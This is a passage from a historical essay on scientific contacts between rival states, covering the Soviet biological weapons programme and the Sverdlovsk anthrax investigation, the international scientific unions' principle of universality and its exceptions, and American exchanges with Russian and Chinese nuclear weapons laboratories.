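The talks continued in London in April 1989, and when the delegations met in Moscow on 6 October, the Soviet side had become very forthcoming. According to the minutes of the National Academy of Sciences (1989), Sergei Prozorovsky, who directed a large epidemiology institute, proposed that each country set up a committee of legislators, officials and independent scientists, and the Americans liked the idea. Each committee would monitor its own country and inspect the other, and its members would hold permanent visas.

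The next day they became the first foreigners to visit the Institute of Military Medicine in Leningrad. Its director told them that it did no classified work and produced nothing in large quantities, and its equipment looked primitive compared with that of Ovchinnikov's institute. Their itinerary did not include one of the secret programme's main research centres, which was also in Leningrad.

Leitenberg writes that Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's major institutes, defected to Britain that same month. Zilinskas dates the defection to March 1989, but the later date fits better with what followed. In March 1990 the American and British governments jointly asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders and senior officials raised it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

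Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove that Gorbachev knew about it, although the military also habitually lied to him. The Politburo had begun discussing what it called "Special Problems" in November 1986, a month after the academies' first meeting, though nothing connects that discussion to the scientists. The Politburo considered destroying the stockpiles while keeping the rest of the programme. The National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal papers in which the leadership debated the cover-up, which it decided to continue even after Pasechnik had begun to talk.

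Boris Yeltsin, the first president of post-Soviet Russia, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. More people defected that year. In September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its military biological institutes, but talks on how to arrange it ended in 1996 without result. The institutes remained closed to both countries, and under Vladimir Putin the government went back to saying that the Soviet Union had done only defensive research.

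### How Meselson solved the Sverdlovsk case

Meselson had been working on the Sverdlovsk deaths since 1980, when the CIA asked for his help. He thought the official explanation of bad meat was plausible because people had kept falling ill for six weeks, while textbooks gave anthrax an incubation period of five to seven days. A cloud of spores would have passed in hours, but bad meat could sit in refrigerators. He had also noticed that four villages with dead livestock lay in a straight line, which could have been the path of a cloud, but a main road ran the same way.

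Matthew Meselson decided that only a visit to Sverdlovsk could settle what had caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak there, and he spent more than a decade trying to arrange one. In August 1986 Soviet officials invited him to Moscow instead and told him that contaminated meat was the cause. He published their account without making clear that he was not endorsing it, and critics called him a Soviet apologist.

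Meselson's chance came through the academies' talks. At the 1988 meeting, his hosts had paired him with a Soviet biologist, Alexei Yablokov, and Meselson took him out for crabs and jazz in Baltimore. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson read that Yablokov had become Yeltsin's adviser on health and the environment and was looking into the outbreak, so he wrote to offer help. Yablokov replied that Meselson could come if somebody in the city invited him, and the local university did.

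The authorities had confiscated the doctors' records, but a member of parliament had obtained a list of victims from the KGB. Meselson's wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, went from house to house asking families where each victim had lived and worked at the time. When the team plotted the answers, nearly all of them fell in a narrow strip running from the military compound towards the villages where the animals had died. The two victims outside it were truck drivers, who could have passed through it. Weather records showed only one day when the wind had blown steadily in that direction.

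The team published its findings in 1994. The victims had inhaled spores from the military compound, and since the release had happened on a single day, some of them must have fallen ill weeks after the longest incubation period given in textbooks. Yampolskaya, who had helped Nikiforov answer Lederberg's questions in 1986, co-wrote the study. She had told Lederberg then that she had only just learned of the political quarrel over the outbreak, and her part in the study makes it more likely that she was telling the truth as she knew it. Meselson suspects that the lie began with the commander of the compound, who would not have wanted to report to Moscow that he had killed people living nearby. If this guess is right, the government may at first have believed the false account it gave to others.

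### Why the ban failed to restrain the Soviet Union

Thousands of Soviet biologists worked in the programme, and none exposed it abroad until 1989. Their silence is poor evidence that they never accepted the norm, because people in a police state may keep quiet about work they oppose. The KGB's briefings also suggest that officials thought the staff needed a justification. There is a much stronger case that the few people at the top never accepted the norm. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov understood exactly what they were proposing, and nobody has reported that they had scruples.

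The delegates of 1986 fit a different explanation, in which scientists shared the norm but had no power to apply it. They seem to have been sincere, but what they said made no difference. Other Soviet scientists did have influence. In the 1960s some had apparently helped persuade their leaders to limit missile defences. Ovchinnikov had at least as much access to the leadership as they did, and he used it to obtain money for his field. The government then sent people without such access to talk to the Americans, and foreign colleagues could easily assume that this delegation represented the whole Soviet scientific community.

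The lack of verification explains more, I think it is fair to say, than either of these.

Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for starting it, and inspections would have reduced that chance. Inspectors might have missed a few experiments in a civilian institute, but standby factories are much harder to disguise. Inspections would also have given the BWC's supporters in Moscow the practical argument that the country would be caught.

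But detection alone would not have been enough to stop the programme. Washington and London knew about it from Pasechnik and still could not get Gorbachev to end it. Prozorovsky's inspectors would also have needed the army's cooperation. In 1989 the chief of the General Staff had to approve even the Americans' four-hour visit to a laboratory with no classified work, and he did so only at the last minute.

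## The international scientific unions and the principle that all scientists may take part

The American and Soviet biologists who met in the 1980s relied on a special arrangement between two academies. Scientists from rival states more often meet at congresses of the international scientific unions, each of which covers one discipline, such as physics or astronomy. According to Larkin Kerwin, a Canadian physicist who became secretary general of the physicists' union, the union organised meetings, spread information faster and set standards, units and names. Its "unofficial goal", he said, was to improve international understanding (quoted in Lalli and Navarro, *Globalizing Physics*, 2024).

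From 1931 the International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) brought the unions together with national academies. In 2018 it merged with its counterpart for the social sciences to form the International Science Council (ISC), which has about 250 member organisations. National members of a union can vote, propose officers and send delegates. Governments took an interest in membership because it could look like diplomatic recognition.

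The first international scientific unions barred some scientists because of their citizenship or politics. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) later defended what it called the principle of universality, under which scientists may take part regardless of either.

### The boycott after the First World War

Between October 1918 and July 1919, delegates from twelve Allied nations met in London, Paris and Brussels and founded ICSU's predecessor, the International Research Council. According to Fox's *The International Research Council and Its Unions* (2019), the council's guiding principle was to exclude Germany, Austria, Bulgaria and what remained of the Ottoman Empire from the new organisations. Scientists from these countries could not attend the congresses, and the founders did not plan to review the statutes until 1931.

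The boycott's supporters objected to "To the Civilized World!", a 1914 manifesto signed by German scientists that denied German war guilt and war crimes and, according to *The boycott against German scientists and the German language after World War I*, "glorified German militarism". The signatories had used their scientific reputations to defend their army, so their Allied colleagues had some reason to treat them as participants in the war. But the ban was based on nationality, so it also covered scientists who had not signed the manifesto.

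Scientists from neutral countries joined the new organisations and immediately began lobbying to let the Germans back in. In August 1922 Australia's research council voted unanimously for an end to the ban, according to a newspaper report headlined *The ban should be lifted*. According to Physiology News, Edward Sharpey-Schafer, who had lost two sons in the war, invited physiologists of every nationality to a congress in Edinburgh, although Belgian and French physiologists threatened to stay away.

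The boycott ended in 1926 because Germany joined the League of Nations, not because of anything the signatories had done. The exclusion contributed to a lasting decline of German as a scientific language, but it also seems to have made some German scientists more defiant, since they started a counter-boycott that delayed the reconciliation.

### Membership without recognition

After the Second World War, Germany and China each had two governments, and the unions had to decide whose scientists to admit. In October 1958 ICSU's General Assembly declared that joining a union had "no implication to recognition of the government or the country" concerned. The historian Simone Turchetti calls this the principle of political non-discrimination and describes how the physicists applied it in a chapter of *Globalizing Physics* (2024).

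The West German physical society objected to an East German application, claiming that it already represented every physicist on German territory. The union's president, the Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi, felt bound by the principle, and an East German committee joined in 1960. The union also offered membership to the physical societies of Beijing and Taiwan. Taiwan's accepted, so Beijing's refused.

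The rule worked only if governments agreed that a seat in a union had no political meaning. East Germany probably wanted a seat partly because it looked like diplomatic recognition, and Beijing objected to Taiwan's seat for the same reason.

### East German scientists and the Allied Travel Office

Western governments did not recognise East Germany, so its citizens could not use their own passports to visit the West. They had to apply for a temporary travel document at the Allied Travel Office in West Berlin. The United States, Britain and France were responsible for the office, and all NATO members agreed on the rules. A British minister told Parliament that the office did not disclose its reasons for refusing an application (Hansard, 1965).

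The office issued far fewer documents after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. When the office kept an East German team out of the 1962 ice hockey world championship in Colorado, the United States faced so much criticism that it asked NATO to endorse the ban. NATO did so in January 1962, for all its member states. Very few East Germans could travel west that year, and almost none in 1963.

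No East German physicist could attend the union's conference on semiconductors in Exeter in July 1962. East Germans also missed a symposium in Copenhagen, and the physicist Gustav Hertz could not go there to present a medal to Niels Bohr's wife. A member of the House of Lords complained that the ban would also keep East Germans out of the chemists' congress in London. East European authorities in turn began refusing visas to West German physicists.

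The physicists' union discussed the ban at length in Bombay in January 1963. Its president, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, wrote to NATO's head of scientific affairs, the American physicist William Allis, who never replied. The union's secretary general, Pierre Fleury, met Allis and tactfully called East Germany the Soviet zone, but Allis promised nothing. ICSU's president asked the academies of the countries that ran the travel office to lobby their governments.

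In July 1963 the British government announced a compromise that let East German scientists apply to travel as members of an "all-German delegation" (Hansard, 1963). This allowed some geophysicists to attend a congress in California that August. But it required East Germans to appear alongside West Germans as if there were only one Germany, and the president of the East German academy discouraged members from accepting. The East German authorities refused exit permits to nine scientists who hoped to attend a crystallography congress, and geneticists could not assemble a joint delegation for their meeting in The Hague. East German scientists now needed permission from two hostile authorities, both with political reasons to refuse.

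That November, ICSU's General Assembly in Vienna resolved to take "all measures within its powers" to ensure participation "without any political discrimination", and created a special committee to address the problem. ICSU later set up a Standing Committee on the Free Circulation of Scientists. The wording in Physics Today's *ICSU and IUPAP* covers representatives of member organisations and invited observers at the council's own meetings, which is much narrower than a right for every scientist to attend every congress.

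The ban weakened mainly because Denmark, a NATO member, objected. A Danish physicist raised the matter in NATO's science committee in October 1963, but Allis cut off the discussion as too political. Denmark's ambassador then told NATO's governing council about Hertz. In November the West German ambassador conceded that the restrictions had damaged the alliance politically, and proposed letting East Germans travel without an all-German delegation if they avoided political activity.

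The travel office announced rules of this kind in April 1964, according to Hansard (1964). Physics Today's *Visa restrictions eased* (1966) reported further concessions for scientists attending conferences in NATO countries. In the year to June 1968, the office issued 1,384 documents for travel to Britain and refused 10. These figures, from Hansard (1968), cover all East Germans, not just scientists.

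Turchetti credits Bhabha and Fleury with drawing international attention to the ban, but not with ending it. The unions could only appeal to governments, while Denmark took part in the governments' decisions. The unions gained more leverage over countries that wanted to host congresses in 1974, when the physicists' union resolved to withdraw its sponsorship from any conference whose host country turned scientists away only because of their nationality. In guidelines issued the same year, the International Council of Scientific Unions told unions to obtain written assurances from organisers before arranging a meeting.

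Sponsors could also divide scientists without banning anyone. From 1959 NATO helped pay for well-known physics summer schools at Les Houches in France and Varenna in Italy. Physicists from any country could attend, but NATO covered expenses only for those from member countries, who made up most of the 700 participants at Les Houches up to 1966.

### China, Taiwan and the names of two cities

The dispute over China lasted much longer. After the Communists won the civil war in 1949, the Nationalist government continued on Taiwan, and each government claimed to represent the whole country. *The China crisis* (Liu, 2018) describes the consequences for the International Astronomical Union. Liu is a mainland astronomer who takes Beijing's side throughout.

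Mainland astronomers attended the union's 1955 assembly in Dublin and paid their overdue fees. In the spring of 1958 the union received an application from Taiwan, which Liu says the US government had orchestrated to isolate Beijing. Liu quotes a biographical memoir of the astronomer Leo Goldberg, published by the US National Academy of Sciences, that supports much of this account. According to the memoir, Wallace Brode, the State Department's science adviser, wanted Goldberg to make Taiwan's immediate admission a condition of the American offer to host the 1961 assembly, although Taiwan had no astronomers at the time.

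The union's executive committee at first postponed a decision on Taiwan because mainland China, and perhaps the Soviet Union, might leave. After the 1958 assembly in Moscow, it admitted Taiwan by five votes to two. The vice-presidents from the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia argued that there was too little astronomy on the island to justify membership. Their scientific argument was good, but they would probably have sided with Beijing anyway.

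Zhang Yuzhe, the president of the mainland society, protested that Taiwan was a province of China, and his society withdrew from the International Astronomical Union (IAU) in 1960. China left the other scientific unions at the same time, according to the catalogue description of Montmerle and Zhou's *China and the International Astronomical Union*. Mainland astronomers stayed out of the IAU for two decades.

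Beijing took China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and its relations with Washington improved after President Nixon's visit in 1972. But the astronomers' union could not expel Taiwan without breaking its own statutes. In August 1979 six delegates from the mainland and one from Taiwan came to its assembly in Montreal to look for a way to include both. The outcome, recorded in *Letters exchanged between Professor A. Blaauw and Professor Y.C. Chang*, was that the union would seek a solution "on the principle of one China, embracing the Mainland and Taiwan". Adriaan Blaauw was the union's outgoing president, and Chang is another spelling of Zhang's name.

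By May 1980 the two sides had settled the remaining problem of what to call the organisation in Taiwan. China would have two member bodies, listed as "China Nanjing" and "China Taipei" after the cities where they had their offices. Beijing could point to the word "China" in both names, neither of which mentioned a government, and Taiwan's astronomers kept their membership. The resolution in the International Astronomical Union's *XVIIIth General Assembly* (1982) ratified the listing "as a temporary measure". The listing was still in use in 2018, when the union had 666 individual members under Nanjing and 74 under Taipei.

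ICSU reached a similar settlement in the early 1980s, and its Taiwanese member took the name Academy of Sciences located in Taipei. The International Science Council's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2025) still do not define Taiwan's status. Under these rules, academies from the same "country, territory or region" share a single vote and must agree on how to cast or divide it. An academy that wants to join must first seek the support of any existing member from the same place, and that member may recommend a lower category of membership. The rules apply everywhere, but they can make it hard to reopen a settled dispute.

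The arrangement has worked well enough for the International Science Council (ISC) to receive support from both sides. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) thanks the China Association for Science and Technology, a research centre in Taipei and the US National Science Foundation. But the arrangement depends on nobody asking what the names mean. Liu insists that they are the official names and should be used at every event, but also writes "China Taiwan", which is not in the agreement.

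Mainland Chinese scientists were absent from the unions and from Pugwash for much of the period in which China built its first nuclear weapons. Western scientists who wanted to discuss arms control with Chinese colleagues therefore had few existing relationships to build on, although attending the unions' congresses would be very unlikely to have stopped the weapons programme.

### Russia after 2022 and the case for exclusion

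Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 revived the argument over boycotts. The International Mathematical Union had planned to hold its congress in St Petersburg that July. Within days of the invasion, it moved the congress online and its General Assembly to Helsinki, but Russian mathematicians could still take part. Germany's main research organisations recommended freezing cooperation with Russian state institutions. The International Science Council (ISC) condemned the invasion's effects and warned that isolating whole scientific communities would harm everyone. Unlike the unions, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, answers to governments. It let its cooperation agreement with Russia expire in November 2024.

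Supporters of exclusion argued much as their predecessors had in 1919. The Russian Union of Rectors, which represents university heads, publicly backed the war, and research institutes can help an army directly. Excluding these institutions denies a government prestige and technology, and shows that other scientists do not regard the war as normal. But thousands of Russian scientists and science journalists signed an open letter against the invasion, at some risk. A ban on all Russians would have punished them along with the rectors. Suspending ties with institutions while admitting individuals answers part of this objection, though the effect may be much the same for a scientist who loses an institutional grant.

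The International Council for Science (ICSU) had earlier made the general case against boycotts in its *Statement* on Israeli scholars. It argued that research benefits all of mankind and depends on scholars' freedom to talk, travel and publish. Many people who support a boycott would accept this and still think a war important enough to justify the loss. A more practical objection is that boycotts cut off the colleagues who might argue with their government, and rarely come with clear terms for when they will end.

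Israeli universities provide recent evidence on the second point. VERA's *The Academic Boycott* (2026), a report from the universities' own task force, found that reports of new boycotts rose only moderately between October 2025 and March 2026, but that existing ones continued despite the ceasefire in Gaza. The task force campaigns against boycotts, so its interpretation of the boycotters' motives needs some caution. If it is right that existing boycotts continued, the boycotters either had not promised to stop when the fighting did or wanted more than a ceasefire.

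A boycott could in principle enforce restraint if it depended on conduct, but none of these did. The unions could suspend an academy whose institutes worked on banned weapons and readmit it once inspectors had access. To do this they would need to know what the institutes were working on, and they do not. In 1986 Joshua Lederberg visited a Soviet institute linked to the biological weapons programme and could not tell what the Soviet government was doing.

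### What the International Science Council's rules require now

The statutes of the International Science Council (ISC) used to list the grounds on which nobody should face discrimination, including citizenship and "political or other opinion". The draft *Revised ISC Statutes and Rules of Procedure* (2023) prints this old text beside the proposed one. The statutes in force since January 2025 have no such list. They name the freedoms to obtain a scientific education, to take part in producing knowledge, and to promote and communicate science for the good of humanity and the planet.

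They also say that responsibilities constrain these freedoms. Scientists must promote science in inclusive ways, meet scientific and ethical standards, share accurate information and contribute to "the effective and ethical governance of science". The shift towards responsibilities began under ICSU. *Responsibilities of scientists underlined by scientific community* (2011) reports that ICSU's General Assembly concluded that year that the principle of universality had concentrated on freedoms, and that scientists should pay equal attention to their responsibilities.

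The list probably disappeared in a revision of March 2024, since the minutes in the International Science Council's *2025 General Assembly* (2025) record votes on only three minor changes. If conference organisers turn a scientist away because of citizenship, the scientist can no longer cite a sentence in the statutes that forbids it. The ISC still supports the idea. It renewed its position on academic boycotts in July 2024, and its undated guidance opposes restricting access to conferences because of citizenship or political opinion.

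The 2023 draft also let the General Assembly suspend a member that brings the ISC into disrepute, and the current statutes keep this power. The draft did not mention Russia or define disrepute. The rule might well cover an academy caught helping with a secret weapons programme, but it might also cover one that had merely embarrassed the ISC.

In January 2025, members of the International Science Council (ISC) proposed two resolutions, one on freedom and one on responsibility. In the first, they condemned the refusal of visas to genuine scientists because of their nationality, origin or beliefs. In the second, they asked the ISC to explore a framework of "War-Science Ethics", noting that scientific advances had greatly increased the destructive power of modern warfare. Neither resolution related to an agenda item, so the assembly referred both to the governing board without adopting them.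 The unions strongly supported the visa resolution and were already planning a statement of their own, but the minutes record no similar support for the resolution on war.

Governments often say that science should be "as open as possible and as closed as necessary". In June 2025 the International Science Council's board warned in *International scientific collaboration* that this "must not be extended beyond legitimate need", but it did not explain what counts as legitimate. That is the difficult question for restraint, because withholding a dangerous result and shutting out a foreign competitor can both look necessary.

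Much of the pressure on this principle in 2026 came from the United States. The Australian Mathematical Society asked the International Mathematical Union to reconsider Philadelphia as the site of that year's congress. In its letter, *To the International Mathematics Union* (2026), the society cited visas, immigration officers and American involvement in a war. In June, ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, condemned a proposed American rule that would restrict federally funded researchers' work with certain foreign organisations. A similar dispute arose that year over American sanctions at an AI conference.

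The ISC held its 2026 members' meeting in Beijing in October, the first time China had hosted it. More than a thousand people from 88 countries and regions attended the meeting and the public conference before it, according to *以科学为舟赴美好未来* (Dai, 2026), a report in a Chinese state newspaper. The conference issued a Beijing Science Declaration on 21 October. As quoted in Beijing Youth Daily's *中外科学界代表发布《北京科学宣言》* (2026), the declaration includes promises to support openness, freedom, responsibility and integrity in science, and to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", a phrase the Chinese government often uses.

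The declaration also calls for responsible artificial intelligence. Zuo (2026), a participant, writes in *《北京科学宣言》* that it identifies risks to research integrity, reliable knowledge, public trust and the environment, among other risks. Zuo's account does not mention weapons or competition between states.

### Universality and restraint

The strongest practical argument for universality is that contacts are easier to keep than to rebuild. The astronomers lost their link with China within months, and restoring it took a change in world politics and several years of negotiation. An essay in APS News (2026) claims that international science organisations have "neutral convening power" even over researchers from hostile nations, and that their collaborations build trust over decades. The astronomers' experience suggests that this trust is less durable than the essay implies.

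The members of a scientific union, unlike those of an epistemic community, do not have to support the same policy. Its members can work together with only common standards of evidence. A union admits astronomers on the basis of their profession, and an academy can remain a member in good standing while some of its institutes work on weapons.

In 1983, as NATO prepared to deploy new American missiles in Europe, East German physicists drafted a resolution for their union's assembly that called on colleagues abroad to take a stand against the deployment. The Soviet Academy of Sciences used the channel the union had kept open to send a similar appeal, expressing alarm at NATO's decision and demanding restraint. The East Germans also wanted to rid Europe of nuclear weapons altogether, but both groups directed their specific complaints at NATO's missiles, as their governments did. Some of the academy's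 institutes were then working for the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

At the Beijing meeting, the Nobel prize-winning astronomer Brian Schmidt said there was still plenty of room for academic cooperation in most non-military fields, and that such cooperation builds trust for future crises. This is plausible, and it may be the most the unions can offer. But scientists who want their governments to hold back a weapon have to discuss military research, which his argument leaves out.

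## Contacts between American, Russian and Chinese weapons laboratories

Some scientists from rival states did discuss military research with each other, because designing nuclear weapons was their job. In the 1990s the American weapons laboratories worked with their counterparts in Russia and, on a much smaller scale, in China. These scientists knew far more about the weapons than most people at Pugwash, and their governments already relied on their advice. They also knew secrets, so they needed permission to talk to foreigners.

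### Russian and American weapons designers

The Russians initiated contact between the weapons laboratories. In 1990, two years after specialists from both countries had measured explosions at each other's test sites, American weapons scientists went to Moscow for technical talks linked to the test-ban negotiations. Hecker (2017) recalls that Viktor Mikhailov, a senior Soviet weapons official, spontaneously invited them to the secret nuclear city of Sarov. According to Physics Today's *Doomed to Cooperate*, the Russians already had proposals for joint research, while Siegfried Hecker, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, struggled to get US government permission to talk to them. The energy secretary, James Watkins, agreed in December 1991, and the laboratory directors exchanged visits in February 1992.

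After the Soviet Union collapsed, the main danger was theft. Hecker (2017), in *Doomed to Cooperate*, counts more than a million kilograms of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs, in the former Soviet states. American and Russian scientists began with basic physics, which didn't require sharing secrets, and then worked on the security of weapons and material.

Hecker (2023), in *Epilogue*, reports that nobody stole or sold a Russian nuclear weapon and that very little material went missing. This outcome was much better than many in the West had feared. Hecker helped lead the programme, so he is not a neutral judge, and a wider American aid programme and the Russians' own guards also deserve credit. In addition, both governments wanted to prevent theft, and neither had to give up a weapon it valued.

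American and Russian priorities later diverged. The American government wanted to keep working on security, while the Russian government no longer wanted help with its own nuclear sites and preferred joint science and civilian nuclear energy. Each government regarded doing the work the other wanted as a favour. The work had already been declining for a decade when the Ukraine crisis began in February 2014, and both governments then refused to let their weapons scientists meet.

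*Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a master's thesis, applies Haas's concept to this history. It finds that in the chaotic early years a transnational community of experts defined what the two countries should work on, but that it lost influence as the Russian scientists lost resources and bureaucratic interests divided the group. The start of the programme fits this account well, since the laboratories had proposals before Washington had a policy.

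### Panofsky and the Chinese weapons scientists

An American, the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, made the approach to China while advising its government on building a particle collider. He also chaired the US National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control, which had held private talks with Soviet scientists during the 1980s. *Controlled Exchanges* (Wang, 2019) describes how he started similar talks in Beijing, drawing on Panofsky's diary and Chinese memoirs.

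On 23 May 1988 Panofsky met about thirty people at a physics institute, including the chief designer of the Chinese hydrogen bomb. Zhu Guangya, a leader of the weapons programme and the man Panofsky most wanted to meet, stayed away. In a 1963 report for the prime minister, Zhu had called the Limited Test Ban Treaty a "big scam" because it banned the atmospheric tests China still needed but allowed underground tests, which the superpowers could use instead. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who had known Zhu since their student days, brought him and Panofsky together for lunch. Zhu mentioned some "political sensitivity" and promised to do his best.

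Zhu had to get clearance from the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. That October a small group of Chinese scientists met Panofsky's committee for two days. One of them, Hu Side, later recalled that they reported to Zhu every night and that he suggested what to ask and say. They were clearly not speaking only for themselves, but the American arguments reached a leader of the weapons programme within hours.

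During the talks, Hu told the Americans that a ban on tests above ten kilotons would have little military significance. Designers mainly needed to test the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a hydrogen bomb, and it usually yields less than ten kilotons. He wanted the superpowers to cut their testing to one to three explosions a year instead.

The talks stopped after the Chinese government crushed the Tiananmen Square protests in June 1989. In 1991 Zhu became chairman of the American committee's regular partner, the new Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control, whose members all worked for the government. That October Zhu, who had spent his career building nuclear weapons, led a delegation to Irvine, California, where he said that "the military significance of nuclear weapons has been exaggerated". He used this claim to argue that every nuclear power should promise not to use the weapons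 first, which was already Chinese policy.

### What the laboratories did together

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai with friends in the weapons programme, arranged for Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s. Five more Americans went in 1990. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, says the hosts knew that three of the five were associated with American intelligence. Chinese weapons scientists toured the three American weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) in February 1994. They asked to see the Nevada test site in return, but the US Department of Energy refused.

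Hecker hoped to start with basic science, as in Russia, and later discuss the safety of the weapons. But in July 1994 the State Department authorised only exchanges on arms control and non-proliferation, which officials from six government bodies supervised. In *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), Prindle, who managed the China projects at Sandia, describes a modest programme that sent no money to China.

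The main project was a week-long demonstration of how to protect nuclear material, held near Beijing in June 1998. The Chinese provided a vault-like room, the nuclear material in it, and instruments that measure such material without damaging it. The Americans brought sensors, an alarm display and accounting software. Such a system lets guards see whether anyone has entered the vault and lets managers check whether its contents still match the records.

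In August 1997 American scientists held a workshop in Beijing on how weapons experts help their government control nuclear exports. Eighteen people travelled 28 hours from Mianyang, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. One of the academy's representatives concluded that "the government has to listen to us". The workshop cannot have inspired the new export rules China issued the same week. But it may have helped the academy claim a part in enforcing them.

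Two Chinese institutes turned down a joint study of seismic waves from mining explosions. One of them had run China's nuclear tests and feared that the data would help foreigners calculate the yields of those tests. The fear was reasonable, because yield estimates depend on the local rock, and Agnew had already taken pieces of rock home from Lop Nur for Los Alamos to analyse. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), what American visitors learned about the geology and depth of the Chinese tunnels later helped the United States estimate Chinese yields more precisely.

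The effect on the security of Chinese nuclear material is harder to judge. Hecker writes that American cooperation greatly improved protection at all Chinese nuclear sites, but also that he is not sure how much the military sites adopted. His evidence is much better for the civilian sites, where Americans kept working after the weapons laboratories lost contact.

### China's signature of the test-ban treaty

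China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. Richard Garwin, who had worked on the American hydrogen bomb and was the longest-serving member of Panofsky's committee, later counted the signature among the achievements of the committee's talks with the Chinese group. Wang, who had little access to Chinese archives, thinks the talks may have helped but finds their effect hard to measure.

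The timing suggests that China signed the test ban once its weapons scientists had finished testing. They had expected a complete ban since 1986, two years before they met Panofsky, and had persuaded their government to speed up its tests. They obtained a second accelerated series after the United States proposed a ban in 1992. In March 1994 Du Xiangwan, a senior weapons scientist, told Hecker that China would certainly sign, but only after a few more tests. China carried out the last one on 29 July 1996 and announced a moratorium within hours.

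The laboratory exchanges began with workshops in 1996, too late to explain the decision. The academy's talks began early enough to have had some influence. They gave Zhu's colleagues practice in discussing a ban and encouraged him to train arms control specialists, which probably made it easier for the weapons programme to accept the treaty. But the same people used their understanding of arms control to get more tests done first.

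Panofsky also believed that the talks had helped persuade China to stop defending "peaceful nuclear explosions", and so to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. He Zuoxiu, a physicist who had argued for such explosions in the talks, said he changed his mind because of the pollution they would cause, not because of Panofsky. Medeiros (2001) lists an exception for peaceful explosions among the points that still divided the United States and China when the test-ban negotiations began in 1994, so China had evidently not given up the idea when it joined the treaty.

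The Americans did not learn everything the Chinese weapons scientists were doing by meeting them. In October 1994 Hu Side, by then head of the academy, hosted Hecker in Mianyang. That same week, without Hecker's knowledge, the academy exploded a nuclear device at Lop Nur. The Chinese scientists told him they needed the remaining tests to make their weapons safer. Hecker now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the October test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. A major safety improvement did follow in July 1996, so the scientists' explanation was true but incomplete.

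### The Cox Report

In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October it widened the inquiry to espionage at the weapons laboratories. In 1995 a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, an American submarine-launched warhead.

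The committee's report accused China of stealing the designs of the most advanced American warheads. It also objected to the exchanges, in a passage that Di Capua (1999) quotes in *The Cox Report and the US*. The committee argued that even when the official agenda covered only arms control, visits let Chinese scientists meet Americans "outside of official meetings" and identify people who might have useful information. It added that the Chinese had misled the Americans about their aims, and that the US government had never properly weighed the risks against the benefits.

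This is a serious objection, because a scientist can give away a lot without handing over a document. Confirming that an approach failed, for example, can save a rival years of work. Di Capua, who worked on the programme at Livermore, replies that the laboratories recognised the risk from the start and took steps to manage it. The summary of his paper, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* (1999), refers to "elaborate controls". The laboratory was defending its own conduct, but the close supervision from Washington that had frustrated Hecker supports its account.

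A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the evidence for the director of central intelligence. It concluded that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage and had probably used it to guide its own designs rather than to copy American ones. The panel also saw potential value in the laboratory contacts and wanted a separate assessment of them. The informant appeared in 1995, before the first joint workshop, so what he brought cannot have come from the joint projects, though the timing does not rule out earlier visits as the source.

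Hecker's defence of the exchanges partly supports their critics. He argues that China wanted to learn how American laboratories worked much more than it wanted particular secrets, and that it later rebuilt its weapons academy along American lines. No rule about classified documents could have prevented this. But China could also learn how the laboratories worked from published work and from scientists who had studied in the United States, so ending the visits would probably not have prevented it either.

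In March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen secrets from Los Alamos, and the government fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, but he spent months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. The judge apologized to him. Congress and government agencies strongly discouraged further contact with the Chinese, and Beijing broke off relations with the American laboratories.

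Around 2004 both sides tried to resume contacts. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of Chinese weapons research, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". Linton Brooks, the American official responsible for the laboratories, could get his colleagues to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Hu told Hecker that Qian insisted because many Chinese people had believed the Cox Report, and even friends and relatives of the Chinese bomb's pioneers thought their achievements were stolen. The accusation of theft had made cooperation politically damaging in Washington and humiliating in Beijing, and the scientists who wanted to resume it could not overrule either government.

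### A glossary of a thousand terms

The talks between Panofsky's old committee and the Chinese Scientists Group survived the Cox Report, but the two sides often misunderstood each other. The Diplomat's *Can China and The U.S. Speak ‘Nuclear’?* (2012) quotes a description of such dialogues as "chickens talking with ducks".

The word "deterrence" caused particular trouble. In English it means discouraging an opponent from doing something. The usual Chinese translation is *weishe*, which *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations* explains as "winning without fighting", so "coercion" would be a closer English equivalent. An American who said that his country's weapons existed only for deterrence could therefore seem to be admitting that they were meant for coercion.

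The American and Chinese groups had been meeting for nearly twenty years when they discussed writing a glossary in April 2006. The National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* describes how the Chinese drew up a first list and the two teams then worked by email, met twice in Beijing and sent the draft to reviewers in both countries. They settled the text of about 1,000 terms in November 2007 and published it in 2008.

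Most terms needed only a translation, but some needed an agreed definition because one language had a single word for things the other distinguished. Chinese, for instance, uses *anquan* for both safety from accidents and security against theft. A few terms meant different things to soldiers and diplomats even within one language, so the teams printed more than one definition.

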